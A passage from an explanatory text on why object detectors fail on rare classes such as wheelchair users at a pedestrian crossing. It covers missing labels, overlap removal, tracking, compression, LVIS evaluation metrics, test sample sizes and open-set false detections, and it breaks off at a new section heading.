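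Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025), in *CHEM*, measure hallucination in a model's own output. They split the restored and true images into wavelets, components that each describe detail of one size at one place. On calibration images, they find an interval around the model's value for each component that contains the true value 99% of the time. On test images, only the part of an error beyond the interval's radius counts:

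score = min(max(|restored − true| − radius, 0), cap)

If the radius is 0.05, an error of 0.04 scores 0 and an error of 0.12 scores 0.07. The formula uses the size of the difference, so erased detail counts as much as added detail.

By this measure, a more accurate model can hallucinate more. When Li and colleagues trained U-Net, a common network, to sharpen images of galaxies, hallucination eventually rose while the training error kept falling. Among models that enlarge photographs, DPS did well on average squared error but poorly on hallucination, especially on its worst images, and RAM showed the reverse. The score requires the true image, so a developer can use it to choose a model in the laboratory but not to check a foggy frame from the crossing, which has no fog-free copy.

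### Candidate regions and unlabelled objects

A two-stage detector first gives each region an objectness score, which estimates whether the region contains any object. It passes the highest-scoring regions to the classifier and drops the rest. The score doesn't use class labels, but the network learns what objects look like from the labelled boxes, and 99,900 of the 100,000 boxes at the crossing show cars or pedestrians, so a low, wide shape on four wheels may score poorly. It may still be among the 1,000 regions the detector keeps, though a crowded scene has more regions that could outscore it.

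Missing labels make this worse. During training, a region that overlaps no labelled box counts as background. So if an annotator overlooks a wheelchair user, the detector learns from that image to treat wheelchair users as background.

As with class frequencies, training pulls the score towards the share of similar-looking regions that carry the label. If annotators labelled 100 wheelchair users and overlooked 50, the best score for a wheelchair user in plain view is 100/150, or 0.67. If they overlooked 150, the best score is 0.40, and a threshold of 0.5 discards them all. Overlooking 50 cars among 90,050 would lower the best score for cars only to 0.999.

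The calculation treats labelled and overlooked people as indistinguishable and assumes that training uses every region. Many training procedures sample only some of the background regions in each image, which weakens the effect. Procedures that select the highest-scoring background regions strengthen it, because they will pick unlabelled wheelchair users. Equalization loss in its standard form doesn't help, because it still lets background regions push the rare class's score down.

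The class list can create the same problem even when annotators make no mistakes. The official nuScenes challenges exclude wheelchairs from scoring. If a developer trains a detector only on the scored classes and does not set the software to ignore the areas around wheelchairs, every wheelchair in the dataset is treated as background. If the developer later adds "wheelchair user" to the list, training has to reverse what the detector learned.

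### The threshold, overlapping boxes and tracking

Suppose the classifier scores the half-hidden figure behind the van 0.34 for "wheelchair user" and 0.66 for "pedestrian". Some software keeps only the highest-scoring class for each region, so it drops "wheelchair user" whatever the threshold. Other software keeps every class above the threshold, which means both labels at 0.3 but only "pedestrian" at 0.5. A single threshold for all classes is therefore stricter in practice for classes that tend to score low.

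The next step removes duplicates, because a detector usually draws several boxes around one object. The standard procedure, non-maximum suppression, works as follows:

1. Keep the box with the highest score.
2. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with it exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5.
3. Repeat with the highest-scoring box that is left.

The procedure cannot distinguish a duplicate from a second object close behind the first. For example, when a companion pushes a wheelchair towards the camera, the companion's box might be 70 pixels wide and 190 tall, and the wheelchair user's 90 wide and 140 tall. If the boxes share 9,800 square pixels out of a combined 16,100, their IoU is 0.61. If the companion's box then scores 0.92 and the wheelchair user's scores 0.61, the software deletes the wheelchair user's box.

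Developers can avoid this with a common setting that compares boxes only within a class. The companion's box can then no longer remove the wheelchair user's, but the figure behind the van can keep two boxes, one for each label. When two wheelchair users are side by side, one of their boxes can still be removed. Every version removes the lower-scoring of the boxes it compares, so a class with low scores loses boxes more often when its neighbours belong to other classes.

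A tracker links detections from one frame to the next. To suppress false alarms, many trackers report an object only after several detections in a row. If a false alarm appears at a given place in 1% of frames, independently of the other frames, the chance of three in a row there is one in a million.

The rule hurts detection of rare classes far more than detection of common ones. The table's figures hold if a person is in view for ten frames and the frames are independent of each other.

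| Recall in a single frame | At least one detection in ten frames | Three detections in a row within ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 40% | 99.4% | 31% |

At 40% recall, the detector finds almost every wheelchair user in at least one frame, but the tracker reports fewer than a third of them. These figures assume that frames are independent. In real video, a van that hides someone in one frame usually hides them in the next, so detections and misses both come in runs, and the share actually reported could be higher or lower. If the tracker links only detections of the same class, a label that flickers between "pedestrian" and "wheelchair user" causes further losses, because each change restarts the count.

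### Making the network smaller

A camera on a pole has little computing power, so developers often compress the detector. They can prune it (set some of its weights to zero) or quantise it (store its numbers with less precision). They usually judge the result by overall accuracy.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, at each level of pruning. They then tested whether the change in each class's accuracy differed from the average change.

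| Version | Overall accuracy | Classes that changed differently from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.7% | – |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit integers throughout | 76.5% | 119 |

The test used a 5% significance level, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would count as affected by chance alone. The result for 16-bit numbers is close to what chance would produce, and the result for heavy pruning is well above it. Some affected classes gained relative to the average, but the losses were on average much larger than the gains.

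Hooker and colleagues also collected the images on which the pruned copies' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned copies. At 90% pruning, these made up about a tenth of the test set. They were already hard for the uncompressed model, which got only 40% of them right. People who inspected a sample judged that 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes, against 9% of other images. They also judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, against 9% of other images, so part of what a model loses in compression is label noise.

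ImageNet has roughly similar numbers of images per class, so the table doesn't show that classes with few examples suffer most. The evidence on unusual images is more relevant to rare objects, and it fits Feldman's argument that a model has to memorise rare subtypes, which uses up capacity. Some of the damage from pruning may be avoidable. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) attributes most of the uneven damage in small network-intrusion detectors to a pruning recipe that treats each layer separately, and a smaller part to pruning itself. Those detectors process tables of numbers instead of images, and the paper does not claim to overturn the earlier results.

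The newer evidence on object detectors mostly concerns overall scores. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) converted YOLO detectors to 8-bit integers. The detectors ran about 1.5 to 3.3 times as fast and lost about 3 to 7% of mAP on clean images. A loss of that size could come from an even decline across all classes or from a near-total failure to detect a few of them.

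Quantisation can also erase every detection. Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *CucumberVision at the Edge*, ran a detector that needs no overlap removal on a small computer to measure cucumbers in a greenhouse. After they converted the whole network to 8-bit integers, it ran 2.43 times as fast but detected nothing in any image. The network's last layer stores box coordinates (up to 640) in the same block of numbers as confidence scores (up to 1). Quantisation gave the whole block a step size of 7.71, so a confidence of 0.85 was about a tenth of a step and rounded to zero.

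Better calibration could not have fixed this. An 8-bit number has 255 steps, so covering 640 pixels requires a step of at least 2.51. Anything below half a step, about 1.25, rounds to zero, and confidence cannot exceed 1. When Kaur and colleagues left the last layer at full precision, the detector found the cucumber in every image again, but the speed-up fell to 1.37. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) reports a similar failure, of unknown cause, in another compressed YOLO detector, whose 8,400 candidate boxes kept their coordinates but all had class scores of zero.

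An operator will notice when a detector finds nothing. A milder rounding fault that removed only scores below 0.25 would be easier to miss, because cars would still appear on the screen but many wheelchair users would not.

### The same detector at a hospital entrance

Suppose the city moves the camera to the hospital entrance again, this time with one wheelchair user for every four pedestrians. Another half-hidden figure appears, and what the camera can see is again 50 times as likely for a wheelchair user as for a pedestrian. Under Bayes' rule, the odds that the figure is a wheelchair user are now 50 to 4, or a probability of 93%. The detector still returns 34%, because it learned a ratio of one wheelchair user to 99 pedestrians.

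A developer who knows both ratios can correct the output by multiplying the odds:

corrected odds = 50/99 × (1/4) / (1/99) = 12.5

This raises the logit of "wheelchair user" relative to the other class by 3.2, the natural logarithm of 24.75. Ordinary logit adjustment would raise it too much, because it treats the two classes as equally common.

Without the correction, the detector gives "wheelchair user" more than 50% only when the evidence for that label is stronger than 99 to 1, although anything stronger than 4 to 1 would be enough at the hospital. It therefore mislabels every wheelchair user whose image provides evidence between those two ratios.

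The correction requires the new ratio, and counting the detector's own reports gives the wrong one. Take the earlier rates, 40% recall and 1% of pedestrians mislabelled. Of 10,000 people at the entrance, 2,000 use wheelchairs. The detector reports 800 of them and adds 80 pedestrians, so wheelchair users seem to make up 8.8% of arrivals instead of 20%. If the developer has measured both rates on labelled images, the true share can be recovered:

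(0.088 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01) = 0.20

This works only under pure label shift. If glare at the entrance cuts recall to 25%, the detector reports 580 wheelchair users and the formula returns 12%. The correction would still help, but not enough. It also cannot recover anyone the proposal stage or the clean-up model has already removed.

### Fog, blur and a new camera

Bad weather and new equipment change the images themselves, and by Bayes' rule detection of rare classes should get worse first. Suppose fog at the crossing cuts the evidence for the correct class from 1,000:1 to 50:1. The probability assigned to the correct class then drops from 91% to 34% for a wheelchair user, but only from 99.999% to 99.98% for a pedestrian. If the fog were so thick that the image gave no evidence for either class over the other, the detector would still assign "pedestrian" a probability of 99%.

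As fog weakens the evidence, the detector's output moves back towards the class frequencies in its training data. Background is by far the most common kind of region, so the detector eventually misses pedestrians and cars too, but later than rare objects because their scores start higher. This assumes that the detector responds to fog as it does to any other weak evidence. A detector trained only on clear images may respond less predictably, and may even give higher scores.

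Accuracy on real camera footage can differ widely between classes even before conditions worsen. *DIALER* (2026), a paper on analysing video on small computers near the camera, reports results for a model run on four video streams without retraining. The model's overall accuracy was 88.8%. It was right for 98.4% of cars and 95.5% of people, but for only 73.1% of buses, 67.2% of motorcycles, 66.8% of bicycles and 53.8% of trucks, the last four of which were rare in the streams. The errors were concentrated in a few pairs of classes. These figures come from ordinary operation, without added blur or fog, so they support only the first half of the argument.

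Tests with artificial corruption show large losses but average them over classes. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the mAP of four recent detectors falls steadily as corruption of COCO images increases. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) reports that YOLO-World, which detects objects named in a text prompt, fell to almost zero mAP under severe noise and severe pixelation, so rare and common classes were both lost. Seeing which classes were lost first would require each class's recall at a fixed threshold under milder corruption, which these averages don't include.

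A breakdown by object size comes closer. A camera with a wider lens or a higher mounting captures each object in fewer pixels. *Detect Anything in Real Time* (2026) reproduces part of this by shrinking COCO images from 1,008 to 644 pixels per side, which leaves each object about 41% of its pixels. The table shows results from that paper, including those for a version with 16 blocks of the network removed.

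| Version | AP, all objects | AP, small objects | AP, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, 1,008 pixels | 55.8% | 40.3% | 70.7% |
| Full network, 644 pixels | 39.1% | 12.4% | 65.4% |
| 16 blocks removed, 1,008 pixels | 47.6% | 32.5% | 62.0% |

Lowering the resolution reduced AP by more than two thirds for small objects and by less than a tenth for large ones, while removing blocks reduced it by 8 or 9 points for both groups. Small objects had the lower AP to begin with, so a low starting score does not by itself determine how much AP falls. The ​loss also depends on whether the change destroys the details that the class depends on. After a change of camera, detection may decline less for a wheelchair that fills half the frame than for a common object far away, and it may fail completely for a thin cane. Some of the loss also came from badly fitting boxes, as AP fell from 73.4%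 to 63.9% at an IoU cut-off of 0.5, but from 61.5% to 39.9% at 0.75.

Compression can reduce accuracy more when images are degraded. Hooker and colleagues tested their pruned classifiers on images with added noise, blur and fog. With 90% of weights removed, accuracy under one type of noise was 40% lower than the unpruned model's on the same images, compared with 8% lower under a change of brightness. A developer who approves a compressed detector on clear daytime images has therefore not tested it for a noisy night camera. Preparing for such conditions during quantisation may not be enough. Karimov and colleagues calibrated their detectors on a mix of clean and degraded images and found no consistent improvement.

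Moving a sensor can change its data as much as weather does. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which laser-based detectors had to work with scanners in new positions, or on drones and four-legged robots after training on data from cars. Even mounting the crossing detector on a higher pole changes the outline of a seated person. The 100 training examples of seated people may include no view from that angle, while the 9,900 examples of pedestrians are more likely to include a few.

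## How are failures on rare classes measured?

Suppose the detector at the imaginary crossing reaches an AP of 0.80 for cars, 0.70 for pedestrians and 0.05 for wheelchair users. Mean AP, which weights every class equally, is 0.52. An average weighted by the number of boxes is 0.79, because 90,000 of the 100,000 boxes show cars. If AP for wheelchair users then dropped to zero, mean AP would fall to 0.50, but the weighted average would still be 0.79.

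Counting every class once gives rare classes more influence, but each class's influence shrinks as the number of classes grows. When Luo and colleagues raised AP for their worst class by two points, the average over their eight classes rose only from 58.2% to 58.5%. With 1,203 classes, a drop from 50% to zero in one class lowers the average by 0.04 points.

Researchers therefore also report mean AP for groups of classes with similar frequencies. Papers define these groups differently, so a figure for rare-class AP means little without the cut-offs used. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), which covers detectors that work on laser scans, puts classes with more than 50,000 labelled objects in a "many" group, those with 5,000 to 50,000 in "medium", and the rest in "few". *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) instead counts the training images a class appears in, and calls the class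 "rare" if there are 1 to 10, "common" if there are 11 to 100, and "frequent" if there are more. nuScenes has 503 wheelchair boxes, which puts wheelchairs in the "few" group, but they would be "frequent" under the LVIS rule if those boxes came from more than 100 images.

### How LVIS tests a rare class

LVIS consists of COCO's everyday photographs with new labels. Its current version has 337 rare, 461 common and 405 frequent classes. Checking every image for every class would take far too much work, so annotators check each class in only some of the images. For each class they assemble two sets:

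- a positive set, in which they try to mark every object of the class
- a negative set, in which they have confirmed that the class is absent

The scoring software ignores a class's detections in images outside both sets, so a wheelchair reported in one of those images counts neither for nor against the detector. The detector has no information about which images count for which class, so it has to search every image for everything on the list. Some images in the positive sets are too crowded to label completely. In those images, the software counts misses among the marked objects but not false positives.

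This design makes recall on rare classes practical to measure, but it is a weaker test for invented objects. Gupta and colleagues aimed for negative sets of about 1% of the images, or 200 in a test set of 20,000. A detector that invents a wheelchair in one image out of 500 would do so 40 times in the whole test set, but on average less than once in those 200 images. In a trial with COCO's 80 classes, AP fell by only about 2 points when Gupta and colleagues increased the negative images per class from 50 to 5,000, but that is an average over classes with plenty of training data.

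The labelling procedure also favours objects that people notice easily. Annotators went through the images twice, and an image kept a class label only if they spotted the class both times. A half-hidden wheelchair overlooked in either round would probably never enter the positive set, so a detector could miss it without penalty.

Rare classes have very few test objects. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 3.6 objects per rare class in the validation images, compared with 569 per frequent class. Finding or missing one object can change a rare class's recall by more than 25 percentage points. Partly for this reason, the LVIS challenge server returned only an overall score and no scores for individual classes.

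Averaging over hundreds of rare classes reduces the noise in the result but does not remove it. When Gupta and colleagues trained the same detector several times on an early version of LVIS, the standard deviation of AP was 0.07 points for frequent classes and 0.80 points for rare classes. The current version has a larger validation set, so the noise may now be lower, but a one-point gain in rare-class AP from a single training run is still weak evidence of progress.

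### Recent scores on LVIS

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that outlines whatever a short phrase names. The paper reports a mask AP of 48.8% on LVIS, though its results table gives 48.5%. The previous best was 38.5%. Both results are zero-shot, meaning that neither model trained on LVIS. APE-D, which had trained partly on LVIS, reached 53.0%.

The ten-point lead overstates the progress in finding objects, because mask AP depends on accurate outlines as well as correct detections. When Carion and colleagues scored bounding boxes instead of masks, SAM 3 reached 53.6% and DINO-X, the previous zero-shot leader on masks, reached 52.4%, so most of the lead seems to come from better outlines.

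The main comparison also gives a single average for all of LVIS. Rare classes make up 28% of LVIS classes, so a model could score 48.5% with zero AP on every rare class if it averaged about 67% on the others. Nothing suggests that SAM 3 does this, but the average is not enough to rule it out.

Even a separate score for LVIS's rare group would not fully show how a zero-shot model handles rare objects. LVIS groups classes by how many of its training images contain them, but a zero-shot model learned from other images. SAM 3's training data includes labels for 4 million different phrases, so a class with five training images in LVIS may be well represented in that data.

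Rarity has a clearer meaning for detectors trained on LVIS itself. The best version of balanced group softmax in Gaba's tests reached 16.6% AP on rare classes, 23.1% on common ones and 29.4% on frequent ones. How much it improved on the ordinary detector is unclear, because Gaba gives that detector's rare AP as 8.1% in one table and 0.9% in another, with the same overall score in both. Rare AP therefore rose either about twofold or about eighteenfold. The gain over the original balanced group softmax was one point.

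### Models without confidence scores

Average precision depends on confidence scores, but some vision-language models write box coordinates as text and give no reliable score. Jiang, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, compare such models by recall, precision and F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model reports three wheelchair users, two of them correctly, and the images contain five, its precision is 0.67, its recall 0.40 and its F1 0.50. When precision and recall differ widely, F1 is close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by reporting everything or almost nothing.

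Jiang and colleagues average recall and precision over the classes and calculate F1 from the averages. Grounding DINO, a detector prompted with words, produces confidence scores, so they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and used the one with the highest F1. The table shows some of their LVIS results in per cent, with recall and precision at an IoU cut-off of 0.5. Rex-Omni is the model they built.

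| Model | Recall | Precision | F1, IoU 0.5 | F1, IoU 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 39.1 | 61.2 | 47.7 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.1 | 74.3 | 57.7 | 17.6 |
| SEED1.5-VL | 54.7 | 82.0 | 65.6 | 19.5 |
| Rex-Omni | 54.7 | 78.1 | 64.3 | 20.7 |

The three models that write boxes as text found more objects than Grounding DINO, but fewer of their boxes fit the objects almost perfectly. Jiang and colleagues attribute the models' advantage in finding objects to a better understanding of language, which they say helps with rare classes. The table averages over all classes, so it cannot confirm the claim about rare ones.

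The comparison makes every model look better than it would in use. Grounding DINO's threshold was chosen on the test images, so an operator could not have known it in advance. More importantly, Jiang and colleagues asked each model only about classes that were present in the image. A system at the crossing would have to ask about wheelchair users in every frame. The great majority of frames would contain none, and the model could invent one in any of them. Carion and colleagues' results give some idea of the difference. SAM 3's box AP on LVIS was 52.4% in a test with text prompts, and 54.7% when they counted only images that contained the prompted object.

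Even under these conditions, the best models missed about 45% of the objects in an average class. An operator who wants to miss fewer has fewer options than with an ordinary detector, because there is no threshold to lower.

### The cap on detections per image

The usual LVIS evaluation keeps only the 300 highest-scoring detections in each image, which is fewer than one for each of the 1,203 classes. Detections of rare classes tend to have low scores, so the cap removes them first.

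Dave and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy example that can be applied to the crossing. A detector reports two cars with scores of 1.0 and one wheelchair user with a score of 0.8. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, so the wheelchair user is real 80% of the time. The evaluation allows only two detections. If the detector submits the two cars, its AP is 1 for cars and 0 for wheelchair users, for a mean of 0.50. The mean rises to 0.65 if it replaces one of the cars, which is certainly there, with the less certain wheelchair user, because its AP is then 0.5 for cars and on average 0.8 for wheelchair users.

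The same thing happens on LVIS, where Dave and colleagues raised the cap and scored the same detector again. The figures are AP in per cent.

| Cap per image | All classes | Rare | Common | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.2 | 6.5 | 15.8 | 26.1 |
| 300 | 22.6 | 12.6 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| 1,000 | 25.0 | 16.8 | 24.1 | 29.7 |
| 10,000 | 26.1 | 19.8 | 25.0 | 30.1 |

Under the usual cap on detections, the evaluation discarded enough correct ones to lower rare-class AP by 7 points. Raising the cap made almost no difference on COCO, which has 80 classes.

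A developer can also exploit the cap without improving the detector. Dave and colleagues kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring detections of each class across the whole test set and then applied the usual cap of 300. Deleting surplus detections of frequent classes made room for rare ones, and rare AP rose from 12.6% to 15.5%.

Their correction removes the limit on detections per image and allows each class 10,000 detections across the whole test set, so detections of one class no longer displace those of another. They then rechecked several popular methods. The table compares the three losses with ordinary cross-entropy, the two sampling methods with random sampling of training images, and the larger network with a smaller one. The federated loss, like the other two, reduces the penalty for predicting rare classes.

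| Change to the detector | Gain in AP, usual cap | Gain in AP, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Equalization loss | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Balanced group softmax | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| Federated loss | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| Sampling every class equally | +0.8 | −1.3 |
| Repeat-factor sampling | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| Larger network | +3.9 | +3.2 |

The losses raise the scores of rare classes relative to frequent ones, so more detections of rare classes fit under the cap. Most of the losses' advantage disappears when the cap is removed. On rare classes alone, balanced group softmax scored 17.9% under the corrected measure, compared with 18.9% for ordinary cross-entropy. Some of the gains that earlier papers reported for these losses on LVIS may therefore be due to the cap. Repeat-factor sampling and larger networks kept most of their benefit without it.

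The losses could still be useful at the crossing, because a detector with a single threshold for all classes also benefits when the scores of its rare classes rise. The corrected AP cannot measure this benefit. It depends only on the order of detections within each class, so halving every "wheelchair user" score would leave it unchanged.

To measure how scores compare across classes, Dave and colleagues add a second metric, pooled AP. It combines the detections of all classes in one list, sorts them by score and computes a single precision-recall curve. A false "pedestrian" with a score of 0.6 counts as an error ranked above a correct "wheelchair user" with a score of 0.3. The federated loss raised pooled AP from 25.6% to 27.8%, while the other two losses barely changed it.

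Pooled AP weights every object equally, so frequent classes dominate it, and rare classes again need a separate figure. When Dave and colleagues adjusted each class's scores to match its accuracy on the training set, overall pooled AP rose by up to 1.7 points, but the rare-class figure fell under every method they tried.

### Recall at the threshold in use

Suppose two detectors are tested on the same five wheelchair users. Detector A finds all five with scores between 0.30 and 0.45 and makes no false reports, so its AP is 100%. Detector B finds three with scores above 0.9 and never detects the other two, so its AP is 60%. If the crossing light responds only to scores above 0.5, it responds to nobody with detector A and to three people with detector B.

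A developer who knows about detector A's scores can lower its threshold and get the better system. But someone has to look at the scores for that class to find this out, and AP does not show that this check is needed.

Benchmark results can depend on detections whose scores are too low for any operator to use. Gupta and colleagues ran a standard detector with a minimum score of 0.05 and a cap of 300 detections, and measured a rare-class AP of 0.8%. Lowering the minimum score to 0.001 raised the AP to 3.3%. Most of that AP came from boxes with scores under 0.05, which a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 would remove.

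Carion and colleagues count only predictions with scores above 0.5 in their main metric, to imitate practical use. This metric multiplies an F1 score for the masks, measured on images that contain the object, by a correlation that measures how well the model decides whether the object is present. SAM 3 leads LLMDet-L, another model prompted with words, by 48.5% to 36.3% in mask AP on LVIS, but by only 37.2 to 35.1 in the thresholded metric. The two metrics differ in more than the threshold, but an operator choosing between these models would learn more from the thresholded one.

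For the crossing, the most useful figures would be recall for wheelchair users and false reports per hour, both measured at the threshold the city has chosen. AP is still useful earlier, when a developer is comparing detectors and hasn't chosen a threshold.

### Sorting the errors

Recall gives the number of wheelchair users a detector missed but no indication of what to fix. Earlier diagnostic tools explained false positives and left false negatives to a separate analysis. TIDE, the toolkit by Bolya and colleagues, covers both with six types of error:

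- a well-placed box with the wrong label
- a badly placed box with the right label
- a badly placed box with the wrong label
- a second box on an object that already has a higher-scoring match
- a box on background
- an object missed for none of the reasons above

These types can be compared by how much AP rises when each is corrected. In the earlier test with five wheelchair users, the detector made three reports, with scores of 0.9 (correct), 0.8 (wrong) and 0.6 (correct), and its AP was 0.33. Suppose it also labelled two of the remaining three people "pedestrian", with scores of 0.7 and 0.5, and drew no box around the last. Correcting the two labels would raise AP for wheelchair users to 0.68, while deleting the false report would raise it only to 0.40, so the developer should work on the confusion with pedestrians first.

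TIDE's categories describe errors in the detector's output and can mislead developers about which component caused them. Miller and colleagues traced missed objects through the steps inside several detectors and found that TIDE's localisation errors, the badly placed boxes, came mainly from the classification step. A developer who responded to many such errors by improving box placement would probably be working on the wrong component.

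TIDE also has no separate error type for a correct box whose score is too low. Luo and colleagues include one in their scheme, alongside missing boxes, wrong labels and badly placed boxes. This type matters at the crossing because it is the easiest to fix, by lowering the threshold for one class.

### Partial credit for near misses

Standard AP gives no credit for a nearly correct label. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* proposes hierarchical AP, which arranges the classes in a tree and measures how far up the tree two classes first share an ancestor. For example, "pedestrian" and "wheelchair user" are siblings if both sit directly under "person".

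*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) gives the rule for scoring a class that has sibling classes. A detection that matches an object of the scored class is a true positive, as usual, but one that falls on an object of a sibling class is ignored, so it counts as neither correct nor false.

Suppose the false "wheelchair user" report with a score of 0.8 was on an ordinary pedestrian. Standard AP for wheelchair users is 0.33, but hierarchical AP removes that report from the list and gives 0.40.

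This rule credits the class that the detector wrongly reported. A detector that labels every wheelchair user "pedestrian" gets a better score for pedestrians, because those false positives no longer count. Its score for wheelchair users stays at zero, because it still has no true positives in that class. Hierarchical AP therefore penalizes false positives among related classes less than ordinary AP does, but penalizes missed objects just as much.

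The result also depends on how the tree's designer groups the classes. InfraParis groups wheelchair users with cyclists. In a tree that did the same, labelling a wheelchair user "cyclist" would count as a near miss and labelling one "pedestrian" might not, although the second confusion is probably more natural for a camera above a crossing.

### How many wheelchair users does a test need?

A perfect result on a small test proves little. If a detector misses a share m of wheelchair users, and its errors are independent of each other, the chance that it finds all n people in a test is

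(1 − m)^n

A detector that misses 10% of people has a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of finding all 30 people in a test. Statisticians usually rule out a miss rate if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. The table gives the highest miss rate that this rule does not exclude when a detector finds everyone.

| Wheelchair users in the test, none missed | Highest miss rate not ruled out |
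|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For all but the smallest tests, a useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of objects. The first row is close to the situation for a typical rare class in LVIS, where a model could find every object in the test and still miss half of all such objects in general.

To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of wheelchair users, a test must include about 300 of them with no misses. If the detector misses one, the test must include about 470. If a wheelchair user appears once in every 10,000 frames, collecting 300 appearances takes 3 million frames.

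At ten frames per second, that is only 83 hours of video, but the frames aren't independent. If each person stays in view for ten frames, 300 frames with a wheelchair user show 30 people. The test would need ten times as much footage to include 300 different people, and even more if the same residents cross every day.

Recall estimates are also imprecise when a detector finds some objects and misses others. A detector that finds 40 out of 100 wheelchair users has an estimated recall of 40%, but the data are compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 31% to 50%. A developer needs to test each detector on about 390 wheelchair users to have an 80% chance of telling one with 40% recall from one with 50%. Testing both detectors on the same people usually reduces the number needed.

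Developers can film rare objects on purpose instead of waiting for them to appear, as Liu and colleagues did with students in wheelchairs. As with the move to the hospital, the higher frequency does not change recall, provided that the people, wheelchairs and conditions resemble those at the crossing. Many frames of the same three wheelchairs in one car park would not meet that condition. The higher frequency does change precision, so developers have to count false reports in ordinary footage, where wheelchair users are as rare as they will be in use.

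### Rarity and danger

Neither the box-weighted average nor mean AP takes account of what happens when the detector makes a mistake. Suppose the class list at the crossing also included balloons, with made-up figures for the number of misses and the cost of each:

| Class | Objects | Missed | Cost of one miss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 90,000 | 1,800 | 1 | 1,800 |
| Pedestrian | 9,900 | 495 | 20 | 9,900 |
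| Wheelchair user | 100 | 60 | 50 | 3,000 |
| Balloon | 100 | 60 | 0.1 | 6 |

Wheelchair users and balloons are equally rare, and the detector misses the same share of both. Any average based only on frequency treats the two failures as equal, but under these severity weights, missing a wheelchair user is 500 times as serious as missing a balloon. Pedestrians, who are not a rare class, have the largest weighted total.

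How serious an error is depends on the use. Labelling a wheelchair user "pedestrian" is a more serious error for a crossing light than for a car that has to brake. False reports also have consequences, such as a few seconds of delay for drivers, and a full calculation would include them.

A lower total cost doesn't necessarily mean that a detector finds more people in a rare group. Cutting the number of missed pedestrians from 495 to 345 would lower the total cost by 3,000, as much as finding every wheelchair user would. A city that looked only at the total could choose either improvement, and the first would leave the detector missing 60% of wheelchair users. The city could prevent this by also setting a minimum recall for each group of people. If the minimum were 95%, a detector could demonstrate this recall by finding all of 59 different wheelchair users.

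## Why does a detector with a fixed class list report objects that are not there, and how is this counted?

The detector at the imaginary crossing has no label for a delivery robot, so it is correct only if it treats the robot as background. It learned what background looks like from its training images, which may never have included a delivery robot.

### A choice among known classes

Faster R-CNN gives each candidate region a probability for every class on the list and one for background, and softmax makes these add up to 100%. Suppose the robot's wheels and low body lead the detector to give "wheelchair user" a logit of 4, while background gets 3, "pedestrian" 2 and "car" 1. The probabilities are then 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, and the detector reports a wheelchair user. It has no output that means "unlike anything in training". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, by Bendale and Boult, describes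 the same constraint in image classifiers, which have to pick a known class even for pictures that people find meaningless.

The robot resembles a wheelchair to the detector because a logit adds up evidence from visual features, and training adjusts each feature's weight only on regions in the training images. If small wheels near the ground appeared mostly on wheelchairs, they raise the "wheelchair user" logit, and the training images had no wheeled robots to reduce that weight. PASCAL VOC, the older benchmark with 20 classes, includes horses but not zebras. *Expanding Low Density Latent Regions for Open Set Object Detection* (2022) shows a Faster R-CNN trained on it labelling a zebra "horse" with high confidence. A zebra has a horse's legs, head and outline, and training probably never gave stripes a negative weight for "horse".

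Training teaches a detector to reject some unlisted objects. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) points out that many of them appear in the training images without a label, so the detector learns to treat them as background. If litter bins stand in half the training images from the crossing, the detector will rarely call a litter bin a pedestrian. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) calls such objects "known unknowns" and calls objects absent from training "unknown unknowns". Annotators draw boxes only around listed objects, so a developer usually can't tell from the labels which unlisted kinds appeared in the training images.

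Other designs have the same problem even without a softmax. RetinaNet makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so all its scores can be low at once. But its last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of features, so a region whose features lie far enough in a class's direction scores high for that class, however little it resembles the training examples. Dhamija and colleagues call this unbounded open-space risk. Detectors of the YOLO family first estimate whether a region contains any listed object. Dhamija and colleagues found that this estimate is also high for many unlisted objects, so it behaves more like a measure of whether the region contains any object, listed or not.

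Faster R-CNN also makes little use of the background probability it computes. The usual software reports a class if its probability exceeds the threshold, even when background scored higher. With a threshold of 0.3, a region with 0.35 for "wheelchair user" and 0.55 for background is reported as a wheelchair user. Dhamija and colleagues defend this practice, arguing that background often outscores the correct class even for listed objects.

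Wu and colleagues tried the opposite rule, discarding every region where background had the highest score. For a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD-100K, a collection of driving images, precision rose from 61% to 76% and recall fell from 72% to 64%. The correct class must therefore have scored higher than background for most objects in that detector. Still, the rule discarded about one in ten of the objects the detector had found. In the examples Wu and colleagues examined, these were mainly small, half-hidden or badly lit.

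### Labels that come from the surroundings

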